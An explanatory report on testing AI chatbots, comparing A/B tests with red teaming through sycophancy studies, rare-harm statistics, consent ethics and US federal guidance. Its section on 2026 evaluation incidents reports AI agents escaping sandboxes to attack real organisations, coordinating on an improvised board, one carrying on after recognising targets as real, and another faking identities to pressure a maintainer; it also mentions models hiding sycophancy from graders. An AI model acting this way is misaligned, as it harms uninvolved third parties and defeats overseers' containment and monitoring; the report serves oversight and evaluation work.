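People can approve of a reply that is bad for them. Suppose a widow asks the chatbot whether she can take a part-time job without losing any of her benefit, and she clearly hopes the answer is yes. A sycophantic version wrongly says yes, and she gives it a thumbs-up. Three months later, the agency asks for its money back, but the A/B test ended long before then, with the conversation recorded as a success.

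*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this kind of conflict, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a randomly assigned reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, and half used one that the researchers had made less sycophantic.

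| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | 62% higher with the sycophantic reply | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

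Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the study's preprint, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher in both. OpenAI's A/B test used measures like ratings and return visits. A company that ran the third experiment as an A/B test and looked only at those measures would have released the sycophantic version.

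These experiments are good evidence that approval can rise while judgement gets worse, but they leave the size of the lasting harm uncertain because the researchers measured people's stated intentions after a single session. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was in the right, so some participants who became more confident may have been justified.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are an ambiguous measure. People tend to abandon a product that never helps them, but for the benefits chatbot, return visits could even be a bad sign, because a claimant who got a clear answer has no reason to ask again.

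If a company chooses updates by how often users return, its system could also become better at retaining users over time, even if nobody trains it to keep people talking. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the release decision with a step of reinforcement learning. Both favor changes that improve an objective, which in this case is retention.

Suppose developers propose 20 changes to a chatbot, 10 of which make it more agreeable. If the agreeable changes each pass the A/B test 60% of the time and the others 30% of the time, the company can expect to release six agreeable changes and three others. This selection effect is much weaker than training, which can involve a vast number of steps, but it applies to every update that goes through the test.

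### Long-term holdouts and proxy measures

Some effects appear only after months. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT Research Collaboration* found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse wellbeing. The researchers caution that the association does not establish causation, and people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more. A randomised comparison could settle the question, but only if it ran long enough for the effects to appear.

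A long-term holdout does this by keeping a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Suppose 300,000 claimants use the benefits chatbot over six months, and the agency keeps 5% of them, or 15,000, on version A. If 2% of version A's claimants later have to repay money, the comparison has 80% power to detect a rise to about 2.3% among the rest. If the holdout group stays on version A through several updates, the comparison can also reveal a gradual decline that each test was too small to detect.

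A holdout produces results late. By the time the agency detected that rise, around 900 more people would have had to repay money. If version B turned out to be better, the holdout group would have gone without it for six months. The old version may also stop working if a vendor retires the model it uses.

The choice of measure matters as much as the length of the test. GPT-4o remained popular with some users for so long that when OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, an outcry led the company to restore it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. One user said it had talked him out of suicide, while doctors linked it to psychotic delusions in others. OpenAI retired it in February 2026. A six-month holdout that measured satisfaction might well have favoured GPT-4o, so the agency should measure something like repayments or successful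 claims instead.

Another option is to find an early measure that predicts the later outcome, but such a proxy is hard to validate. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) draws on medicine, where a blood marker can be associated with survival among patients even though drugs that improve the marker do not help them live longer. Similarly, claimants with simple cases may rate the chatbot highly and get paid promptly, so ratings could predict payment even if a version with better ratings did not help anyone get paid.

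Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, studies whether offline evaluations can predict the results of A/B tests. To find out, a developer needs a record of many past changes, with the effect of each on both the evaluation and the live outcome. In his illustrative example of a customer-support assistant, the evaluation effects explain 60% of the variation in the live effects. For a new change that raises the evaluation score by x percentage points, his model then gives

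predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around the prediction. A developer who will accept a 5% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help could skip the A/B test only if the score rose by at least 3.8 points. About 7% of changes would reach that mark. Another 3% would do badly enough to reject straight away, and the remaining 90% would still need a live test. Schultzberg also applied his method to 183 interventions from the Upworthy archive of headline tests. The relationship there was so weak that his rule sent every one of them to an A/B test.

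The same reasoning applies when the proxy is a two-week measure and the outcome is measured six months later. The example assumes a record of 200 past changes, which an agency releasing four versions a year would need 50 years to build. By then, the early versions would have little in common with the new ones. If the agency borrowed another agency's record, it would have to assume that the relationship between proxy and outcome was the same in both places.

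Even a well-validated proxy can stop working, and a developer that releases some changes based on the proxy alone no longer sees their real effects. Schultzberg therefore recommends running a full experiment on a random share of those changes.

### Rare harms

Suppose version B doubles the chatbot's disclosure rate of 1 in 50,000. By the same formula that gave 5,300 conversations per group for wrong advice, the agency would need

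7.84 × (0.00002 + 0.00004) / 0.00002² ≈ 1.18 million conversations per group

to have 80% power to detect the change. The two groups together would need about 2.35 million conversations, or roughly a year of the chatbot's whole traffic. During that year, version B would disclose data about 47 times and version A about 24 times.

| Event | Rate with version A | Rate with version B | Conversations per group | Time needed, using all traffic |
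|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility advice | 4% | 3% | 5,300 | Less than 2 days |
| Lookup of the wrong person's record | 1 in 500 | 2 in 500 | 11,700 | Less than 4 days |
| Disclosure, tenfold rise | 1 in 50,000 | 10 in 50,000 | About 53,000 | About 16 days |
| Disclosure, doubling | 1 in 50,000 | 2 in 50,000 | 1.18 million | About 12 months |

A short test on a small share of traffic shows even less. If version B received 10,000 conversations and its disclosure rate had doubled, there would still be a 67% chance of no disclosures. Finding none would rule out only rates more than about 15 times the present one, by the 3/n bound.

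The second row of the table suggests a way around the problem. If the chatbot fetches the wrong record fairly often without showing it to anybody, the agency could count those lookups instead of disclosures. But fewer wrong lookups may not mean fewer disclosures, because a new version might fetch the wrong record less often but be more likely to reveal it when it does. Disclosures are too rare for the agency to check this in live traffic, so it would have to rely on its understanding of how the software works and on deliberate tests of the closed copy.

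### Averages that hide harm to a small group

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's conversations are with claimants who write in Spanish. Version B raises their rate of wrong advice from 4% to 12% and lowers everyone else's from 4% to 2.8%. The overall rate falls from 4% to 3%, the improvement the agency hoped for, but at full traffic 320 more Spanish-speaking claimants would get wrong advice every month, assuming one conversation each.

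In a test with 5,300 conversations per group, only about 106 in each would be in Spanish. An analyst who compared only those conversations would have about a 58% chance of detecting the harm. If the analyst checked 20 types of claimants and made the usual correction for multiple comparisons, the chance would fall to about 20%. The agency could include more Spanish conversations in the sample it grades, but only if somebody had thought of Spanish speakers beforehand.

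Often nobody can identify the vulnerable users in advance. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. At a rate of 0.07%, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if a new version harmed all seven, their experience would barely affect the average rating.

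### Third parties and attackers

An A/B test compares outcomes among the people assigned to each version, so it can miss harm to anyone else. Suppose version B of a chatbot gives a woman's address to her former partner. The partner may be satisfied with the conversation, and the woman may not use the chatbot. If she does, she may be in version A's group, and her complaint would be counted against the wrong version. The agency can correct this by tracing each complaint to the conversation that caused it, but only if the victim finds out how her former partner got her address.

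The experiments on sycophancy suggest that a chatbot can harm people outside the conversation, which users' ratings would not show. When a chatbot persuades someone that he has no reason to apologise, his partner or friend bears some of the consequences. In an exploratory analysis of the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

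Harm can also spread from one group to the other. If version B sends more people to the agency's telephone line, the queue grows for version A's claimants too. Waiting times would then differ little between the groups, even though version B had made everyone wait longer.

Attackers may not take part in the test. If 5% of claimants get version B, an attacker with one account has a 5% chance of encountering it. He may not know that it exists, and if he finds a weakness, he has good reason to wait for the full release before using it. After release, one person can discover a method and share it with thousands, so the rate of successful attacks could rise sharply even though the chatbot has not changed since the test. A two-week A/B test without a successful attack provides almost no evidence about this risk, so the agency has to rely on its red team.

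### How far better measures could go

A defender of A/B testing could reply that OpenAI measured the wrong things in April 2025, and that the method itself did not fail. Early A/B tests of OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, support this reply. The *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the company measured sycophancy in real traffic from these tests and found it 69% less common than before among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

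OpenAI could probably have measured sycophancy in April. Its guidelines for ChatGPT already discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. If OpenAI had graded a random sample of replies from HH and the old version, it might well have seen the problem before release.

However, a measure becomes less trustworthy once developers train against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". A grader that looked for open flattery would then score the model as improved even though it still told people what they wanted to hear. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a similar worry about the longer term.

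Tests by outsiders offer some protection, because the developer has had less opportunity to train its models to do well on them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises two such studies. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. According to the non-profit laboratory Transluce, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to support possible delusions or make users too dependent on it. These results make it less likely that the progress OpenAI reports appears only on its own measures.

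OpenAI's own figures are harder for outsiders to check. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the work reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic conversations, and had warned that future figures might not be comparable. Without a stable method, nobody can tell whether a later fall in the figures comes from a better model or a different way of counting.

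Better measures would therefore have helped with sycophancy, which was common, familiar and possible to grade from a transcript. They help much less with a disclosure that happens four times a month or an attack nobody has tried yet. The organisation also still has to decide how much each measure counts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

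The benefits agency would face similar pressure if a popular new chatbot reduced phone calls. Before the test, the agency could decide that an objection from an experienced caseworker will delay the full release until someone has investigated the objection, however good the ratings are.

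## What harm can the tests themselves do?

An A/B test exposes users to a version that may be worse than the old one, usually without asking them. Red teaming can take place away from users, but testers may have to read disturbing material. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation also broke into the systems of organisations that were not involved in the tests.

### Experiments on people who have not agreed to them

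For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what some people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects posts from friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which involved 689,003 people and tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone. Some people saw fewer positive posts from their friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. A program classed posts by looking for words on a standard list, and each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on any one viewing. Each group had its own control group, for whom the program removed a similar share of posts at random.

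The effects were statistically significant but tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Word counts are a rough guide to mood, and these averages do not show whether the change harmed a few people who were already depressed.

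The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, but accepting a general policy is different from agreeing to a particular experiment. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, let the paper stand, but *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its research protection programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

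Language models also let experimenters write to large numbers of people. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Unlike Facebook's experiment, which hid genuine posts, this one had users arguing with people who did not exist. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

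Asking users to consent to that experiment would have told them which comments to distrust and spoiled the measurement. For tests that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends using a website the researcher controls, where participants can either consent beforehand or get an explanation at the end. It describes the risk of A/B testing on social media as usually minimal, because most tests compare messages or formats.

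### Is it worse to test a policy than to impose it?

Some researchers think that the public judges experiments too harshly. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine domains. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, without a test, but disapproved of assigning the two at random to learn which was better. This happened even when they had no reason to prefer one policy, and even when every option treated people unequally and at random.

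If both policies are acceptable, this objection is hard to defend. Suppose version B of the benefits chatbot raises the rate of wrong eligibility advice from 4% to 5%, and the agency doesn't know it. A test with 5,300 conversations per group would cause about 53 extra cases of wrong advice. Releasing version B to everyone without a test would cause about 2,000 extra cases every month, and the agency might not notice.

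Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubted that people dislike experiments as such. They argued that the apparent aversion could come from how the original researchers had analysed the ratings. If one person gives policy A a 5 and policy B a 3, another gives A a 3 and B a 5, and both give the experiment a 3, then each policy averages 4 and the experiment averages 3. The experiment looks less popular than either policy, although each person rates it the same as the policy they like less. When the critics corrected the analysis, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

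Meyer's team replied that some aversion remained. A follow-up paper, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), reported that people can object to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The tendency therefore seems real, but it does not explain every objection to an experiment.

The argument also fails when staff suspect that one version is worse. It justifies the test by comparison with giving version B to everyone, but nobody should plan to do that with a version they distrust. Before the full release of the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI's testers had said that it felt slightly off. If the red team had shown that version B reveals addresses, the agency would have to fix it before a live test, however useful the data might be. The argument does not justify the Zurich experiment either, since few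 people would accept invented rape victims in every discussion on the forum.

### When US human-subjects rules apply

The main US rules on research with people are in Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The basic set is called the Common Rule because many federal departments and agencies have adopted it. It generally applies to an A/B test only if one of those bodies conducts or funds the test and the test is research on human subjects. Research here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator obtains information about by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

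If the rule applies and the study is not exempt, an institutional review board (a committee that protects research participants) must approve it. Investigators normally need each participant's informed consent, but the board can waive consent under certain conditions, including that the risk is minimal and that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

Much commercial testing falls outside the Common Rule because the company pays for it. As Verma noted, Facebook did not have to follow the rule when it collected its data. Many companies could also say that they test to improve a product, not to contribute to general knowledge. Kohavi and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where evaluating a minor change in usual care may not count as research just because it is randomised. The distinction is less clear when a company runs a test for its own purposes and later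 publishes the results as science. Separate Food and Drug Administration rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, even when a company pays for them.

An ethics review does not guarantee that researchers will ask participants for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, for instance, describes an A/B test of advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. A review board at the University of Texas at Austin found the study exempt. The researchers did not seek consent, because Meta's platform handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only aggregate figures.

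If the benefits agency is a federal body that has adopted the Common Rule, its test meets the rule's condition about who conducts or funds it. Staff might argue that they are only improving a service, not doing research, but this would be less convincing if they planned to publish lessons for other agencies. Even if the test is research, the rule exempts federal projects that study or improve public benefit programmes, including the procedures for claiming benefits, provided the agency lists the project publicly before it begins. The Common Rule would therefore probably allow the agency to run the test without asking each claimant, although privacy law might impose other limits.

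An exemption would not help a claimant who loses a month's payment because of wrong advice. The agency could put a notice on the chatbot's page and let people opt out before the program assigns them to a version. The comparison would still be fair among those who remained. The agency should also correct the mistakes it finds. In the test described earlier, graders found 371 conversations with wrong advice. Staff should contact those claimants, who might have missed a payment or claimed one in error.

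### Strain on people who handle harmful content

Red-teamers who test how a chatbot responds to suicide, child abuse or violence have to write about these subjects and read the replies. Because there is little direct evidence of how this affects them, much of the concern comes from the experience of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement does not show how common such injuries are. Red-teaming also differs from moderation in that red-teamers may have to think up abuse themselves and stay in character as the abuser.

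Anthropic surveyed the crowdworkers in its 2022 exercise and found that they generally enjoyed the task and did not report significant negative emotions. This is reassuring about short, voluntary sessions, but people who found the work upsetting may have left before answering. The survey is also weak evidence about specialists who do the work for months.

Anthropic warned its workers about the content and encouraged them to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk. Microsoft's red team recommends that managers give testers mental health support and a way to disengage when they need to. NIST's advice also covers consent and compensation. At the benefits agency, a tester who has experienced domestic abuse should be able to decline the role of the abusive former partner without giving a reason. Automation can reduce exposure, but somebody still has to check the replies that the grader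 flags, which are likely to include the worst ones.

### AI agents that reached real systems

The most serious of the 2026 incidents happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. To measure the models' full abilities, staff had left off the filters that block dangerous requests in public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to get online. They then looked for solutions to their tasks on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

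Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, staff rebuilt the package service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

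Hard tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents had no authorised way to share information, but they used the board to combine their discoveries and encourage one another to continue. A few declined to take part and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning.

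After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six runs. The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and runs evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

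In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real.

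Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. The false instruction explains why the models treated real systems as part of an exercise, but it is a weaker explanation for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) also criticised Anthropic's oversight. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

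The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, with the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some outcomes had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

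Some of AISI's instructions were misconfigured, so agents concluded that they could not solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because other agents exceeded the scope even when they had the information they needed. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such actions are outside these test conditions.

These tests were dangerous partly because they ran without the filters that block attacks. Evaluators turn these filters off to measure how well a model can carry out attacks, and rely on the test environment to protect everyone else. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses around the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the public products would do the same, but they show that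 a badly contained evaluation can harm people who never agreed to take part.

### What evaluators changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, stopped using the research model and began moving risky work into more isolated environments with two separate layers of network controls. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations that use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But responders had let the test continue after an alert in June, so an alert alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

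Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out its response to its own incidents and to AISI's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the changes include better containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. It has added a deliberately misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution, to test whether a model will stop or go beyond what is allowed.

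AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring during each run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which was previously the default in this kind of test.

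A mistake by an outside test supplier can affect several customers. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website during a test in an environment supplied by Irregular. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that contracts require evaluators to record how they configured each test. If someone discovers a fault months later, the customer can find out which of its tests were affected.

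The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's incident, and METR is now examining Anthropic's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary, and that Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, is already its business partner.

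The benefits chatbot is much less capable than these agents, but the model that the agency uses as an automated attacker might not be. The agency should contain both. Before the exercise, staff should check that neither can reach the internet, the live case database or the systems that send emails and letters. They should also tell the attacker truthfully what it may attack. The made-up claimants should not have real addresses, because a fault in the closed copy could send a letter about an invented debt to a real household.

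## What has US federal guidance asked for?

Executive orders and memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, bind the agencies they cover, while the NIST and CISA guidance discussed here is voluntary. Several documents from 2023 and 2024 promote red teaming by name. A/B testing usually falls under a broader term, such as field testing or limited release. The main OMB memo in force since April 2025 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment but names neither method.

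### Executive Order 14110 and its definition of red teaming

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The order directed NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before public release, as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). It also required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests.

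The order defined AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. Under this definition, dedicated teams usually do the work using adversarial methods, and the flaws can include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The benefits agency's testers would meet the definition when they played the abusive former partner, and probably when they played the widow with an honest question. But the definition set no minimum for skill, time or number of attempts, so an afternoon of prompting by two staff members might also have met it.

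President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. OMB had already adopted the order's definition in a memo that stayed in effect until April, and similar wording remains in NIST's guidance on generative AI.

### The 2024 memos

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. Agencies had to follow them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

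One practice was to test the AI "for performance in a real-world context", under conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. An agency was not supposed to use the AI unless the results showed that it would bring its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. OMB encouraged agencies to do the final stages of testing through pilots and limited releases. It also advised them to extend new features gradually where possible, to leave time to notice problems.

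This advice resembles a staged rollout. The benefits agency could have followed it by running an A/B test, giving version B to a random 5% of claimants and comparing them with the rest. To follow it, the agency could also have given version B to everyone in one region and watched for complaints, but that would not have shown whether version B caused any change. The testing rules in M-24-10 did not call for a comparison group.

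For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to check whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups. That requirement might have led the benefits agency to grade its Spanish conversations separately and find the harm that did not show in version B's better average.

In the memo's advice on buying generative AI, OMB encouraged agencies to write contracts that required the results of internal or external testing, including red teaming for discriminatory, misleading or unsafe outputs.

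In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made this advice a requirement for some purchases. Its *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, applied the requirement to generative AI bought for general use across an organisation, such as a writing assistant for a whole department. Contracts had to require vendors to document their red-team results, including any from third parties, and the steps they had taken to fix problems. OMB wanted enough detail for an agency to understand the basis of the vendor's conclusions and, where practical, reproduce the results. It also encouraged agencies to have the documentation cover nine categories of risk, including false content and breaches of privacy.

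The requirement did not cover generative AI bought for one narrow purpose, so it probably would not have applied to a vendor supplying the benefits chatbot. Yet a fault in the chatbot could hurt claimants more than a fault in a writing assistant. The requirement also had little time to take effect. For AI that did not affect rights or safety, M-24-18 applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, and to later extensions of existing contracts. The new administration replaced the memo 11 days after that date.

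The same memo told agencies to take steps to compare competing products under the expected conditions of use. This partly resembles A/B testing, but the comparison came before the purchase. Staff could have made it by asking two products the same questions, without involving claimants.

### NIST's guidance on generative AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is a general guide to making AI systems trustworthy. In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), also called NIST AI 600-1. Both documents are voluntary.

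In Appendix A of the profile, NIST warns that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for the setting where people will use the system. Passing a professional licensing exam, for example, does not guarantee that a model will be reliable in that profession. Testing whether users can get round a model's safeguards may not systematically assess its reliability either.

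NIST says that results from laboratory tests or benchmark datasets may not carry over to real use, because a model's answers can depend on small changes in wording and people use models in very different settings. Gaps in measurement also make it hard to estimate risks that develop over a long time. For example, a laboratory test will not record that a claimant had to repay money six months after getting wrong advice.

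The appendix describes "structured public feedback" as a way to evaluate whether systems work as intended and to check the results of more traditional measurements. NIST puts three activities under this heading:

- Participatory engagement, which includes focus groups, surveys and small user studies.
- Field testing, which examines how people use and make sense of AI-generated information, and what happens as a result.
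- Red teaming, which NIST defines in much the same way as Executive Order 14110.

NIST's definition of field testing includes "structured, randomized experiments". This covers A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on how people use a system, although the appendix does not use the term. NIST notes that field tests with large groups can estimate how likely risks are in real interactions, which a red team's success rate cannot do. It also suggests that organisations adapt such tests to measure risks and impacts rather than users' preferences. Nine months later, OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured users' preferences.

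A live A/B test only partly fits NIST's description of field testing, because NIST describes field tests as simulating the conditions of deployment and a live test takes place in deployment itself. The appendix treats feedback from users of a released system as a further option, and recommends informed consent and compensation. Companies usually run A/B tests without asking users first. An agency that wanted to follow the appendix closely could run a randomised test with a paid panel before trying version B on claimants, and tell those claimants about the live test.

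NIST calls red teaming a form of public feedback, which is an odd label because it covers exercises by experts, by mixed groups, and by people working with AI models, as well as contests open to everyone. In a mixed exercise, a few experts might check or rewrite prompts written by members of the public. NIST relates the quality of the results to the testers' backgrounds and wants testers to know the field in which people will use the system. It also recommends further analysis of the results before an organisation bases decisions on them. At the benefits agency, for example, somebody should remind the official in charge that an attack success rate does not measure how often the system discloses information in ordinary use.

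NIST's own ARIA programme later combined red teaming and field testing with tests of the model alone, as NIST (2025) reports.

### CISA's post and the Defense Department's guidebook

In a post for CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing. *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for 'red-teaming' AI* (Baksh, 2024) gives the post's publication date as 26 November 2024. Spring and Bawa describe red teaming as a foundational part of evaluating safety and security, but they do not mention A/B testing. The post imposes no requirements.

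Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, define red teaming as evaluation by third parties, whereas under NIST's definition testers often work with the developers. Microsoft's tests of its own products would therefore count as red teaming under NIST's definition but not under CISA's. An agency whose contract asks a vendor for "red-team results" should specify whether the vendor's own staff may produce them.

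According to the post, CISA also offers other organizations services such as penetration testing and vulnerability scanning, and had begun to receive requests to test language models in this way. The benefits agency could ask CISA to look for security flaws, but would still need caseworkers to check the eligibility advice.

The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook divides the work more clearly than any of the civilian documents discussed here, with separate methods for average and worst-case performance. It is advice for people who test military systems, so the benefits agency could use its approach but is not required to.

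### What M-25-21 requires before deployment

On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both 2024 memos. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster, but it keeps a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI. The memo covers all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. It exempts national security systems, and the minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies.

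AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when an agency decision or action is based on them. One of these uses concerns people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits and decisions about whether they remain eligible.

The benefits chatbot is a borderline case. It does not decide claims, so staff could argue that no agency decision is based on its answers. But a person who is wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, and could lose as much as if the agency had refused her claim. Officials who conclude that a use on the list is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and that officer can overrule them at any time.

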